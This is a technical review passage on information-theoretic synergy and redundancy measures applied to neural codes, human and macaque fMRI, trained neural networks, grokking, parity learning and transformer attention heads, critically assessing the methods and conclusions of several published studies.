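Suppose two neurons always respond alike to one stimulus and differently to another, and each is active half the time in both cases. This is XOR again, so a decoder that ignores the correlation between the neurons gets no information about which stimulus was shown.

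The balance can also be zero when correlations matter. Let the stimulus consist of two independent random bits, $A$ and $B$, and let $K$ be a random bit independent of the stimulus. One neuron encodes $A$ and $K$, and the other encodes $A$ and $K \oplus B$. Each neuron provides 1 bit about the stimulus and the pair provides 2, so $S - R = 0$. But a decoder that ignores correlations recovers $A$ and gets no information about $B$.

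So even a correct measurement of net synergy doesn't show how hard the code is to read. The first example needs only a sum, which any linear probe can compute, while the other two need a decoder that responds to combinations.

### Mixed selectivity

Some neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning that their response depends on more than one variable, such as what an animal sees and which rule it is following. The selectivity is linear if the variables' effects add up, and nonlinear if the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the extreme example of a "grandmother cell", which responds to one combination of features but to none of the features individually.

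Suppose a monkey must press the left button for a circle and the right button for a square under one rule, and the reverse under a second rule. The correct button is the XOR of shape and rule, so no linear decoder can read it from neurons that each respond only to shape, only to rule, or to a weighted sum of the two, no matter how many neurons there are.

Adding one neuron that is active only for a square under the second rule lets a linear decoder read the correct button, or any other division of the four situations into two groups. The neuron plays the same role as the product term in the earlier XOR formula. The advantage grows with the number of variables. Three yes/no variables give eight situations, and there are 256 ways to label the eight "yes" or "no". A linear decoder can read 104 of these labellings from neurons that only add the variables' effects, and all 256 from a population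 with enough nonlinear mixing.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex mix information in this way. The monkeys had to remember sequences of two objects. The neurons' activity spanned many dimensions when the monkeys answered correctly and fewer when they made mistakes, which suggests that the mixing helps with the task.

Mixed selectivity makes single neurons harder to label but the population easier to decode. An experimenter who ignored the rule would describe the extra neuron as a weak detector of squares and miss the property that makes it useful. A decoder trained on the whole population would detect that property.

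It is still unclear how common strong mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) describes features as almost always nonlinearly mixed to some degree, and suggests that mixing helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably. Both papers could be right if nonlinear mixing is widespread but usually weak.

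### A synergistic core in the human brain

In the best-known study of synergy between brain regions, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) scanned 100 people at rest, with no stimulus. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and divided each brain into 232 regions, which gives 26,796 pairs. For each pair, they used ΦID, the extension of PID to a system's future, to measure how much information the two regions carried about their own next states. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* calls this "intrinsic" information, as opposed to "extrinsic" information about stimuli and behaviour.

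Luppi and colleagues focused on persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. They ranked brain regions from lowest to highest by their total synergy with all other regions, then did the same for redundancy. Each region's score was its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. A region with a positive score ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy, but it doesn't necessarily have more synergy than redundancy in absolute terms.

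Regions that process sensation and control movement scored towards redundancy. Association cortex, which combines information from many sources, scored towards synergy, especially in the default mode network (most active during rest and inward thought) and the frontoparietal control network. To relate the scores to mental functions, the researchers used a database of thousands of published fMRI studies. High-redundancy regions matched topics such as vision, hearing and motion, while high-synergy regions matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control.

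Redundancy was also more than three times as strong within the brain's standard networks as between them, and stronger between regions with a direct anatomical connection. Synergy showed the opposite pattern, but the differences were tiny. It averaged 2.41 within networks and 2.47 between them.

Luppi and colleagues then compared humans with other primates. Synergy made up 93.7% of the information in human brains and 90.1% in macaque brains (19 scanning sessions from 10 awake animals), while redundancy was about 1% in both. The prefrontal cortex scored towards synergy in humans but towards redundancy in macaques. They also compared humans with chimpanzees, but only on anatomy. Regions that are larger in humans than in chimpanzees tended to have higher synergy scores, with a correlation of 0.40.

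The scores also correlated with several biological maps. One showed the activity of brain-related genes from parts of the genome that changed unusually fast in human evolution. Others showed the density of synapses (the junctions between neurons), a form of sugar metabolism linked to synapse growth, and the diversity of receptors for chemical signals. The link to synaptic density was weak. Its two components had correlations of 0.22 and 0.28, and neither was significant at the usual threshold after the researchers accounted for the similarity of neighbouring regions.

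Neuroskeptic's post *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?* (2020) quotes the preprint's claim that "synergistic interactions are the fundamental drivers of complex human cognition". The published paper says they have "a crucial role". Both claims go further than the correlations between maps can support, because the researchers did not intervene on synergy.

### What the measure gives for unrelated regions

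Luppi and colleagues computed ΦID with MMI and assumed Gaussian signals. They justified MMI by the agreement between measures for Gaussian variables, but that agreement doesn't cover their target, the joint future of two regions.

The exception matters. Suppose two regions never influence each other and have unrelated signals, but each predicts its own future to some extent. If the first region's past gives $a$ bits about its own future and the second's gives $b$ bits, solving the ΦID equations with MMI gives

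$$\text{persistent synergy} = 2\min(a,b), \qquad \text{persistent redundancy} = 0.$$

If unconnected regions are equally predictable, synergy is 100% of the information, as in the earlier example of two independent units that never change. The human figures of 94% synergy and 1% redundancy are not far from what the method would give for unrelated regions with similar, slowly changing signals, so they are poor evidence that the brain integrates most of its information. The gap of 3.6 percentage points between species could reflect differences in how evenly predictable the regions are.

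Luppi and colleagues found a similar regional pattern when they reduced each signal to two levels, so the pattern doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. The species difference remained when they included only the 28 people whose overall correlation between regions fell within the macaque range, and when they simulated human scans at the slower macaque scanning rate. These controls are useful, but none of them removes the synergy that MMI assigns to independent signals.

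The researchers also tested whether the biological correlations could come from simpler properties of the data. They recalculated the scores in three ways: shuffling the synergy values among pairs of regions, replacing the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with redundancy, and scrambling each signal so that it kept its own rhythm but lost its relation to other regions. They also tried each region's ordinary correlation with the rest of the brain as a score. The table gives the correlation of each score with each biological map.

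| Biological map | Real scores | Shuffled synergy | Random ranks | Scrambled signals | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion since chimpanzees | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Fast-evolving brain genes | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Synaptic density, first component | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Synaptic density, second component | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
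| Sugar metabolism | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Receptor diversity | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.54 | −0.16 | −0.52 |

The paper concludes that artificial scores can't reproduce the results. That is true of cortical expansion and mostly true of the genes, where the artificial scores do much worse. But for receptor diversity, random synergy ranks do exactly as well as real ones, and ordinary correlation does nearly as well with the opposite sign. For the second component of synaptic density, shuffled synergy does better than real synergy.

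The objection that the map merely reflects correlation strength is partly right. Redundancy closely resembles ordinary correlation (0.62 on average across people), and correlation alone can explain some of the score's biological associations. But the link with cortical expansion seems to depend on the real pattern of synergy. Scrambled signals don't reproduce that link, so it can't come only from how predictable each region is by itself.

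### Information transfer between regions

Dohnány, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Information Transfer in the Brain Is Synergistic*, used a different measure on scans of 1,003 people at rest. They started from transfer entropy, which is the information that one region's present adds about another region's next state when we already know the second region's present:

$$I(Y_{t+1};X_t|Y_t) = U_X + S.$$

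$U_X$ is the unique information from the sending region $X$, and $S$ is the synergy between the two regions. Across all pairs of 80 regions, synergy accounted for more than 99% of the transfer. Some sensory and motor regions mostly sent synergistic information, while higher-order regions mostly received it.

Under MMI this result would be nearly automatic, because MMI assigns no unique information to the weaker source, which is usually the sending region. Dohnány and colleagues instead used $I_{\text{dep}}$, which estimates unique information directly, so their result doesn't depend on this property of MMI.

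However, their interpretation is that synergistic transfer depends on the state of the receiving region. Purely additive influence can produce the same result. Let

$$Y_{t+1} = 0.99\,Y_t + 0.05\,X_t + \text{noise},$$

where $X_t$ and $Y_t$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.0174. Raising $X_t$ by 1 raises $Y_{t+1}$ by 0.05 whatever $Y_t$ is. Yet $X_t$ alone gives only 0.002 bits about $Y_{t+1}$, because variation in $Y_t$ drowns out its effect. Once we know $Y_t$, $X_t$ gives 0.097 bits. If redundancy can't be negative, unique information can't exceed 0.002 bits, so at least 98% of the transfer is synergy under any measure.

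Signals in fMRI change slowly, which makes a region's activity predictable from its own past, and Dohnány and colleagues made the receiving region even more predictable by using five time steps of each region's past. One would therefore expect their result if regions simply added small influences to each other's slow fluctuations. The result shows that an observer must know the receiving region's state to detect the transfer, but not that the influence depends on that state.

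They also tracked synergy over time in one participant and found brief bursts across much of the brain. These bursts were almost unrelated to moments of high correlation between regions, whereas redundancy followed those moments closely. If this holds in other people, it would be better evidence that synergy measures something ordinary correlation misses.

### Slow signals, large regions and groups

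A single point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of 100,000 to a million neurons, as Rebbin and colleagues point out in their review, while circuit studies record tens or hundreds. Results can reverse between these scales. In the macaque visual cortex, recordings from fine-grained electrodes showed stronger synergy within a column of cells than between columns, so synergy fell with distance, but in the fMRI study by Luppi and colleagues it rose with distance. Synergy also peaks at the timescale of synapses in small circuits but at much longer timescales in fMRI.

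Faster and more direct recordings also find synergy, so it isn't just an artefact of blood flow. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* reports recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain in five awake marmosets as they listened to sequences of sounds with occasional surprises. Signals from the auditory and frontal cortex carried synergistic information about the surprises. Synergy also appeared within the auditory cortex, at an early stage of processing, which doesn't fit a simple division between redundant sensory regions and synergistic association regions. The two studies measured synergy about different targets, though, so they don't directly contradict each other.

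Task recordings complicate the division further. Rebbin and colleagues cite recordings from the frontal and parietal cortex of macaques in which synergy and redundancy both rose during movement, but redundancy rose more. They suggest that synergy reflects computation, in which a neuron combines several inputs, and that redundancy reflects communication, in which many neurons receive the same result. Studies of lab-grown brain tissue fit this view, since synergy was higher where neurons integrated recurrent inputs and lower where the receiving neuron fed back to its sources. But Rebbin and colleagues warn that such interpretations often go beyond the evidence. Noise can turn an apparently synergistic code into a redundant one, and they consider interventions indispensable for distinguishing mechanism from measurement error.

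Most of these studies also examine only pairs, so they can miss synergy in larger groups. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* uses O-information to search for these groups, and reports synergistic sets of regions that pairwise correlation doesn't reveal.

### How much a neuron-by-neuron description misses

Recordings of spikes and neurons give the strongest evidence against studying a neural code one element at a time. In the fly, summing the information from single spikes missed a quarter of the total, while in the whisker recordings, summing over single neurons missed almost nothing. Neither figure transfers to other brain areas, let alone to artificial networks, but they show that the size of the loss depends on the system.

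We can learn less from the fMRI results than their percentages suggest, because Gaussian estimates miss XOR-like synergy and so can't show how much of it the brain contains.

A synergistic code can still be readable. To measure synergy, an experimenter has to record several neurons together and show that their joint activity predicts something that their separate activity doesn't. So whenever synergy is reliably found, someone with access to all the relevant neurons could recover the information. It is harder to know which neurons to record together and to find out what their joint pattern means.

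## Do neural networks become more synergistic as they learn?

Synergy between units rises during training in some small networks and falls in others. The direction seems to depend on the target and measure researchers choose and on how much spare capacity the network has. This question is much easier to study in artificial networks than in brains, because researchers can record every unit throughout training and then train the same network again from a new random start. The idea that learning builds synergy comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2024, and later work has produced both supporting evidence and counterexamples.

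### Redundancy first, then specialisation

In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A restricted Boltzmann machine is an early type of generative model whose hidden neurons switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Each machine had 20 hidden neurons. At intervals during training, the researchers sampled pairs of neurons and used $I_{\min}$ to decompose each pair's information about the digit.

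At first most of this information was redundant, because the neurons were learning the same things. Unique information later overtook redundant information as the neurons specialised. Synergy rose steadily in bits, but the total information also rose, and synergy never became the largest part of it. Midway through training, about half of the neurons began to lose information about the digit, even though the network kept improving. Tax and colleagues suggest that these neurons may have come to rely on synergy, but say they have no solid explanation.

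They also trained networks of 20 to 500 hidden neurons to convergence. The error rate fell from about 20% in the smallest network to about 5% in the largest, while the average neuron carried less information about the digit. The larger the group of neurons measured, the larger the network in which synergy's share of the information peaked. This suggests that bigger networks spread information over bigger groups, but the shares were small. Synergy made up about a fifth of the information in pairs and only a few per cent in groups of five, where it included only information that no four of the neurons could provide.

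### How many neurons must be read together?

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, found the opposite trend. They asked how many neurons an observer must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label. If $\Pi_\alpha$ is the size of an atom and $m_\alpha$ is the smallest number of neurons that can supply it, their measure is

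$$C = \frac{1}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha.$$

$C$ is 1 when single neurons supply everything and $n$ when all the information requires the whole layer.

Their MNIST classifier had three successive layers of five neurons each, small enough for a full decomposition. They restricted each activation to eight levels during training and analysis, and used SX as the redundancy function. Over 20 training runs, $C$ fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a larger network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, $C$ plateaued until about the tenth pass through the data, then fell almost to 1.

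One possible explanation is that the hidden layers came to resemble the output layer, which had one neuron per digit and therefore a $C$ of 1. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the digit in binary code, for which $C$ is 1.46. After a brief rise, $C$ in the hidden layers still fell below 1.46.

Low complexity doesn't guarantee good generalisation, though. The CIFAR10 network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 68.9% of new ones. Since the measurements used the training images, they show that a network can make labels easy to read from single neurons while partly memorising those labels.

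The choice of measure affects the result here too. An alternative by Reing and colleagues, which averages the remaining uncertainty over groups of each size, fell only early in training and showed no consistent order across layers. The value of $C$ also depends on the number of activation levels. For the XOR of two neurons, each thresholded to give one bit, Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89 with eight levels. The same definition gives 1.42 with two levels, although a single neuron is useless on its own in both cases.

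Gutknecht and colleagues used their Shannon invariants, which don't require choosing a redundancy function. In a similar MNIST classifier, the average degree of redundancy rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then mostly levelled off. The average degree of vulnerability, which counts the neurons whose individual loss would make a piece of information unavailable, fell during training and from layer to layer. These averages don't rule out a rise in some kinds of synergy, but they make a general shift towards fragile, jointly held information unlikely in this network.

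Their image-compressing networks suggest that results differ because some layers have more spare capacity than others. When the narrowest layer had only 12 to 20 units, the smallest layers ended up with the least redundancy and the most vulnerability. A layer near its capacity has less room to repeat information, so it has to use its units more efficiently. Gutknecht and colleagues conjecture that redundancy also helps a network generalise by making it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

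The results of Tax and colleagues needn't contradict these findings. They measured synergy in bits during roughly the first pass through the data, when the total information was still growing, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues tracked an average for as many as 100,000 passes. Tax and colleagues also looked at pairs of neurons from a larger layer. As Ehrlich and colleagues point out, information that looks synergistic within a small sample of neurons may be available from a single neuron outside it. Pairs can also miss higher-order synergy, so measuring them can either overstate or understate the synergy in the whole layer.

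### Is the last layer the most synergistic?

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) report that synergy increases with depth. They trained 20 MNIST classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to at least 96% accuracy. In each layer, they searched for the groups of neurons that, together with the label, had the lowest and highest O-information, a measure of how far redundancy outweighs synergy. Redundancy dominated in the first layer, and synergy dominated in the last.

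The two studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the fall in $C$ across layers. O-information treats the label as another member of the group, so a negative value can come from dependence among the neurons that has nothing to do with the digit. The search also reports extremes, and the most synergistic of the 38,760 groups of six in a 20-neuron layer may be unlike the rest. The networks had all finished training, so the study doesn't show whether learning produced the pattern.

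Clauw and colleagues tested the importance of synergistic neurons by resetting the most synergistic ones to their initial weights and retraining them while keeping the other neurons frozen. Accuracy dropped less than when they chose neurons at random or by how much information each carried alone. Choosing by single-neuron information was no better than choosing at random, which is good evidence against ranking neurons one at a time, at least in these networks.

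### Several tasks, lesions and dropout

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, varied the task instead. Their networks had one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. For most results, they measured the synergy in each pair of neurons about the joint state of the next layer, divided it by the pair's total information, and averaged over pairs.

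The simplest networks learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their XOR. After training, the researchers removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially in the XOR networks.

Training with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. A network that may lose any neuron does better if it keeps important information in several places. With strong dropout, removing synergistic neurons from the copying networks had little effect until more than half of the neurons were gone, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to such removals.

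The lesion result supports a link between synergy and performance, but part of it could reflect that some neurons are inactive. A neuron that never activates has zero synergy with every other neuron, and removing it changes nothing, so ranking neurons by synergy partly separates active neurons from inactive ones. Removing neurons in order of how much information each carries alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

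In a second experiment, agents in a simulated 3D world had to move forwards or backwards depending on the types of barrier around them. Synergy rose when agents that had learned a two-bit XOR went on to a three-bit XOR, although they never fully mastered the second task. It didn't rise when the new task required the same XOR but a longer walk to the reward. Synergy therefore seems to depend more on how many sources an agent has to combine than on how many tasks it learns.

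The third experiment trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks learned two tasks that used the same input channel, or modality, and others learned two tasks that used different modalities. When the two tasks alternated during training, the networks solved both, and synergy was higher in those that used different modalities. When the networks trained on the first task and then the second, those that used different modalities partly forgot the first task and ended with less synergy.

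The measure Proca and colleagues use can't establish their conclusion that synergy supports the integration of modalities, because the score can also be higher when a network keeps the modalities apart. Suppose one hidden neuron carries a bit about the first modality, another carries an independent bit about the second, and the next layer preserves both. This is the two-bit copy again, which has a synergy score of 50% under MMI. If both neurons carry the same bit about a single modality, the score is 0%, yet neither network integrates anything. Proca and colleagues describe separate neurons for separate tasks as a case of unique information, but their measure would count it as partly synergistic. They repeated the discrete analyses with $I_{\min}$, but it has the same problem because it treats the two-bit copy the same way.

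### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly starts to get new examples right. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) credits the discovery to Power and colleagues, who saw small transformers go from near-random to perfect accuracy on unseen algorithmic problems.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for synergy that might explain the jump. Their network had one hidden layer of 250 neurons and learned addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 97. Neither number alone gives any information about the answer, but together they give all 6.6 bits, so the task, like XOR, is entirely synergistic.

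The researchers trained on 40% of the possible sums. They grouped the 250 neurons into ten clusters, searched the combinations of clusters for the lowest and highest O-information, and tracked these two values, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With weak weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), they describe five phases:

1. Redundancy is high and synergy low.
2. The network rapidly trades redundancy for synergy.
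3. Both fall.
4. Both rise quickly.
5. Synergy falls and redundancy rises while accuracy on new sums improves.

With stronger weight decay, the third and fourth phases disappeared and the network generalised sooner. Very strong weight decay prevented grokking, and synergy stayed lower.

The explanations for these measured curves are conjectures. Clauw and colleagues propose that the network combines features into a generalising sub-network while synergy rises, then removes the connections it doesn't need. They also suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict grokking, but they compared only a few training settings and call for more models and statistical tests.

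Their causal evidence is also preliminary. They trained only the most synergistic neurons, with all others set to zero, and these sub-networks still grokked. But in the networks where synergy rose strongly, the neurons left out of the sub-network performed similarly. Perhaps many subsets of 250 neurons are large enough for the task.

More fundamentally, the analysis of the hidden layer includes neither the inputs nor the answer, so it can't show that the synergy has anything to do with addition. It also relies on a Gaussian estimate, which misses the synergy in XOR and would also miss it in modular addition.

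A later study, *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025), links grokking to redundancy. The researchers trained tensor networks, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to sort inputs into three classes. On small images of dresses, sneakers and bags, grokking coincided with a peak in redundancy. On satellite data about crops, the model overfitted and remained synergistic. However, the satellite data had noisier labels, and the researchers measured O-information between the three output scores, not between hidden units. The result still fits the last phase of the modular-addition experiment, in which synergy was falling as the network began to generalise.

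### Why parities are hard to learn

The theory of learning parities gives a reason to expect networks to learn one kind of synergy slowly. In a parity task, each of $n$ independent inputs is $+1$ or $-1$, and the target $y$ is the product of $k$ of them. With $k = 2$, this is XOR in different notation. Any $k - 1$ of the relevant inputs carry no information about $y$, so all the information that the $k$ inputs carry about $y$ is synergistic.

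Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Let $g$ be the rate at which the network's output changes as one weight increases. With squared error, the target affects that weight's gradient only through the average of $y\,g$. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so $g$ can't be strongly correlated with many of them at once. Averaged over all $\binom{n}{k}$ possible targets, the squared signal satisfies

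$$\text{average of } \big(\mathbb{E}[y\,g]\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 100 inputs and $k = 3$, there are 161,700 possible targets, so the typical signal is at most about 1/400 of the typical size of $g$. With $k = 10$, the signal is less than 1/4,000,000 of the typical size of $g$, and random variation between training examples easily hides it.

Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary networks can still learn parities when $k$ is small. The number of training steps grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent that increases with $k$, and is close to the theoretical limit for this kind of learning. The error barely changes for a long time and then drops suddenly, but the weights improve gradually throughout, so sudden generalisation doesn't require a sudden change inside the network.

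In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed how simpler terms in the target can help a network learn more complex ones. To learn $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, a network has to find three inputs at once. The target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ contains the same product but is much easier to learn, because $x_1$ provides a signal by itself and each later term adds only one new input. Abbe and his colleagues argue that training time depends mainly on the largest number of new inputs the network must find in a single step.

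Pure high-order synergy between inputs should therefore be slow to learn, and networks will probably learn simpler patterns first. Many useful combinations are easier to learn. In an AND gate, each input alone gives some information about the output, so gradient descent has a signal to follow. A network could learn that a chemical is dangerous in an enclosed space without solving anything like a ten-way parity.

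Nor does the theory limit synergy between hidden units. Even a target that depends on a single input can end up mixed with noise that only a second unit can cancel, as in the earlier Gaussian example. The reverse is also possible, as a small XOR network shows. With inputs recorded as 0 or 1, let two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,X_1 + X_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,X_1 + X_2 - 1).$$

The output $h_1 - 2h_2$ is the XOR of the inputs. $h_1$ is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, so it carries the whole bit alone. If the atoms are non-negative, the synergy between the hidden neurons is therefore zero, even though the inputs' information about the output is purely synergistic.

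### Cause, by-product or artefact?

Coarse bins can create apparent synergy, but Proca and colleagues found similar overall patterns with several ways of binning activations, so binning alone probably doesn't explain their results. Their other choices, such as making the whole next layer the target or searching clusters of neurons for an extreme value, are harder to rule out as explanations.

Riedl and Rosas argue that learning selects for synergy rather than producing it as a by-product. They cite the multitask experiments and work in which reservoir computers, a type of recurrent network, evolve towards synergistic dynamics and benefit from them. They also expect more capable systems to move from redundancy towards synergy when resources are limited. The results from narrow layers fit this view, but they also support a simpler explanation, that synergy is a side effect of fitting more information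 into fewer units. In experiments by Ehrlich and colleagues and by Gutknecht and colleagues, classifiers improved while their information about the labels became easier to read from single neurons, so learning doesn't always require synergy to rise.

For now, the by-product explanation seems at least as good as the causal one. Lesion experiments show that some synergistic neurons matter to a trained network, but not that they matter because of their synergy, or that synergy made the network generalise. A better test would change synergy during training while holding accuracy on the training data and total information as constant as possible. Clauw and colleagues propose a version of this test for grokking that would apply dropout to the synergistic sub-network. If the network still generalised no later than usual, synergy would be an unlikely cause.

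Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the Pythia language models have no synergistic core before training and develop one as they learn. This shows that training produces the pattern, but not that the models' abilities depend on it.

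## What have information decompositions of transformers found?

Two research groups using the same measure found that attention heads in the middle layers of language models score higher for synergy than heads near the input or output. Both also found that removing the high-scoring heads harms a model more than removing random heads. But the measure can give unrelated heads a high score, and neither group separated a head's synergy from its position in the network. A third study found only redundancy among heads in the first layer of two older models, but its numbers mostly reflect its sample size.

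### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed the design of Luppi and colleagues' brain study, with attention heads in place of brain regions. They gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative tasks and social situations. The prompts included a question about why people wear sunglasses and a request for a poem about a journey through a desert. Each model generated a 100-token response to every prompt.

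At every token, the researchers recorded one number for each head, the length (L2 norm) of its output vector:

$$a(h,t) = \lVert o_h(t) \rVert_2,$$

where $o_h(t)$ is the output of head $h$ at token $t$. They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads, treating each generated token as one time step, and averaged the results over all prompts. Each head's score was its rank for persistent synergy minus its rank for persistent redundancy, as for the brain regions.

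In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, using its experts as units instead of the heads. Experts are the many small networks that replace a layer's single MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

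The architecture alone doesn't produce the core. In the earliest published snapshots of Pythia-1B's training, the scores showed no pattern across layers. The hump appeared gradually as training continued, then stabilised.

### Why unrelated heads can score highly

The scores are differences between ranks, so they average zero over all heads. Unless every head ties, some will look synergistic in any network, even an untrained one. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's profile to run from 0 to 1, which makes a slight hump look as pronounced as a steep one. The location of the high scores is still informative. They gather in the middle layers of several model families, and in Pythia-1B they do so only after training, so training evidently changes something about these heads.

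The heads' synergy scores may not reflect how much information they carry jointly. As in the brain study, the measure assigns synergy to unrelated signals if each predicts its own future. For two heads with independent Gaussian activity, persistent synergy under MMI is 0.14 bits if each head's activity has a correlation of 0.3 between one token and the next, and 1.47 bits if the correlation is 0.8. A head whose activity changed smoothly and independently of every other head could therefore get one of the highest scores in the model.

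The middle-layer hump could mean that training makes these heads steadier from token to token or less correlated with the rest of the network, neither of which is integration. A simple test would pair one head's record from one prompt with another head's record from a different prompt. This would preserve how each record varies from token to token but remove any relation between the two heads. If the hump remained, joint information couldn't explain it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report such a test.

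Sources disagree about which redundancy function Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. Their methods section defines $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas state that the study used MMI, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The evidence favours MMI, because the study used a published ΦID implementation from Imperial College London, and the documentation page Imperial Mind Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID* lists a Gaussian estimate and MMI as the defaults. The two names may also have seemed interchangeable, since MMI is equivalent to $I_{\min}$ for Gaussian sources according to the description of another toolbox, *partial info decomp*. Both functions assign synergy to the independent two-bit copy, so the problem remains whichever one was used.

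The same problem affects another parallel with the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues built two networks of heads, one with links weighted by synergy and the other with links weighted by redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning that short, strong paths connect its heads. The redundancy network was more modular, so it divides more cleanly into communities. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain.

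Unrelated heads would probably produce this contrast too. The synergy between two unrelated heads depends only on how predictable the less predictable head is, so the strongest links all join the most predictable heads. These heads form a single dense cluster, with short paths and no separate communities. Redundancy behaves more like correlation and groups heads that do similar things. The two studies used the same measure, which may account for some of the resemblance between brains and language models.

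### What one number per head leaves out

The length of a head's output shows how strongly the head writes to the residual stream, but not what it writes. If a head added a vector pointing towards "Paris" after one prompt and a vector of equal length pointing towards "Rome" after another, the recorded values would be identical. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length can't capture everything a head's output encodes.

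Reducing a vector to its length can also create synergy. In the earlier example with a signal $Y$ and noise $N$, one unit recorded $Y + N$ and another recorded $N$ almost perfectly. If these two values are the lengths of two heads' outputs, the lengths carry synergistic information about $Y$. But the direction of the first head's output could determine $Y$ exactly, in which case a researcher could recover $Y$ from that head alone.

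The choice of time step also matters. A transformer passes each token through all its layers, each combining what earlier layers have written, before it starts the next token. The analysis compares activity at one token with activity at the next, so it doesn't follow information through the layers, where most people would expect integration to happen. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that time in a transformer can be defined in several ways. They chose generation steps and didn't test whether another definition would change where the core appears.

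The analysis also covers only pairs, and the Gaussian estimate would miss any XOR-like synergy within a pair. Except for the experts in DeepSeek, the analysis leaves out the MLPs, which contain a large share of a transformer's parameters.

### Removing and retraining the high-scoring heads

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed units in order of score, highest first, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Both versions read text the intact model had written, so an early change of wording could not compound. In all four models tested, removing the high-scoring units first changed the probabilities more than removing units in random order.

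A second experiment used MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of units by score (the synergistic units), the most redundant units, or a random selection. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic units and least with noise in the redundant ones.

These results show that high-scoring units matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy. Most of the high-scoring heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a head's synergy from the effect of its position. Neither experiment controlled for this by comparing each high-scoring head with a random head from the same layer.

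Position is not an obvious explanation, though, because other researchers have found that they can remove or skip middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that don't require much integration. Building on this, Riedl and Rosas conjecture about why capable models fail at some easy questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They expect models to fail when an answer depends on combining facts in this way, and expect the middle layers to be indispensable for such questions.

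The ablation experiment used prompts ranging from correcting "He go to school every day" to resolving a moral dilemma. If the core is for integration, removing it should do little harm on the easy prompts and much more on the hard ones. The published results pool the categories, so they can't be used to test this idea.

The small effect of damaging redundant heads also has more than one possible explanation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute it to robustness, since redundant information survives elsewhere when one copy is lost. But they damaged many redundant heads at once, so if these heads mainly copied each other, many of the copies would have been damaged together. For example, ablating two identical units can change an output even if ablating either one alone does not. Either enough copies survived outside the damaged group, or the information these heads share matters little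 for mathematics.

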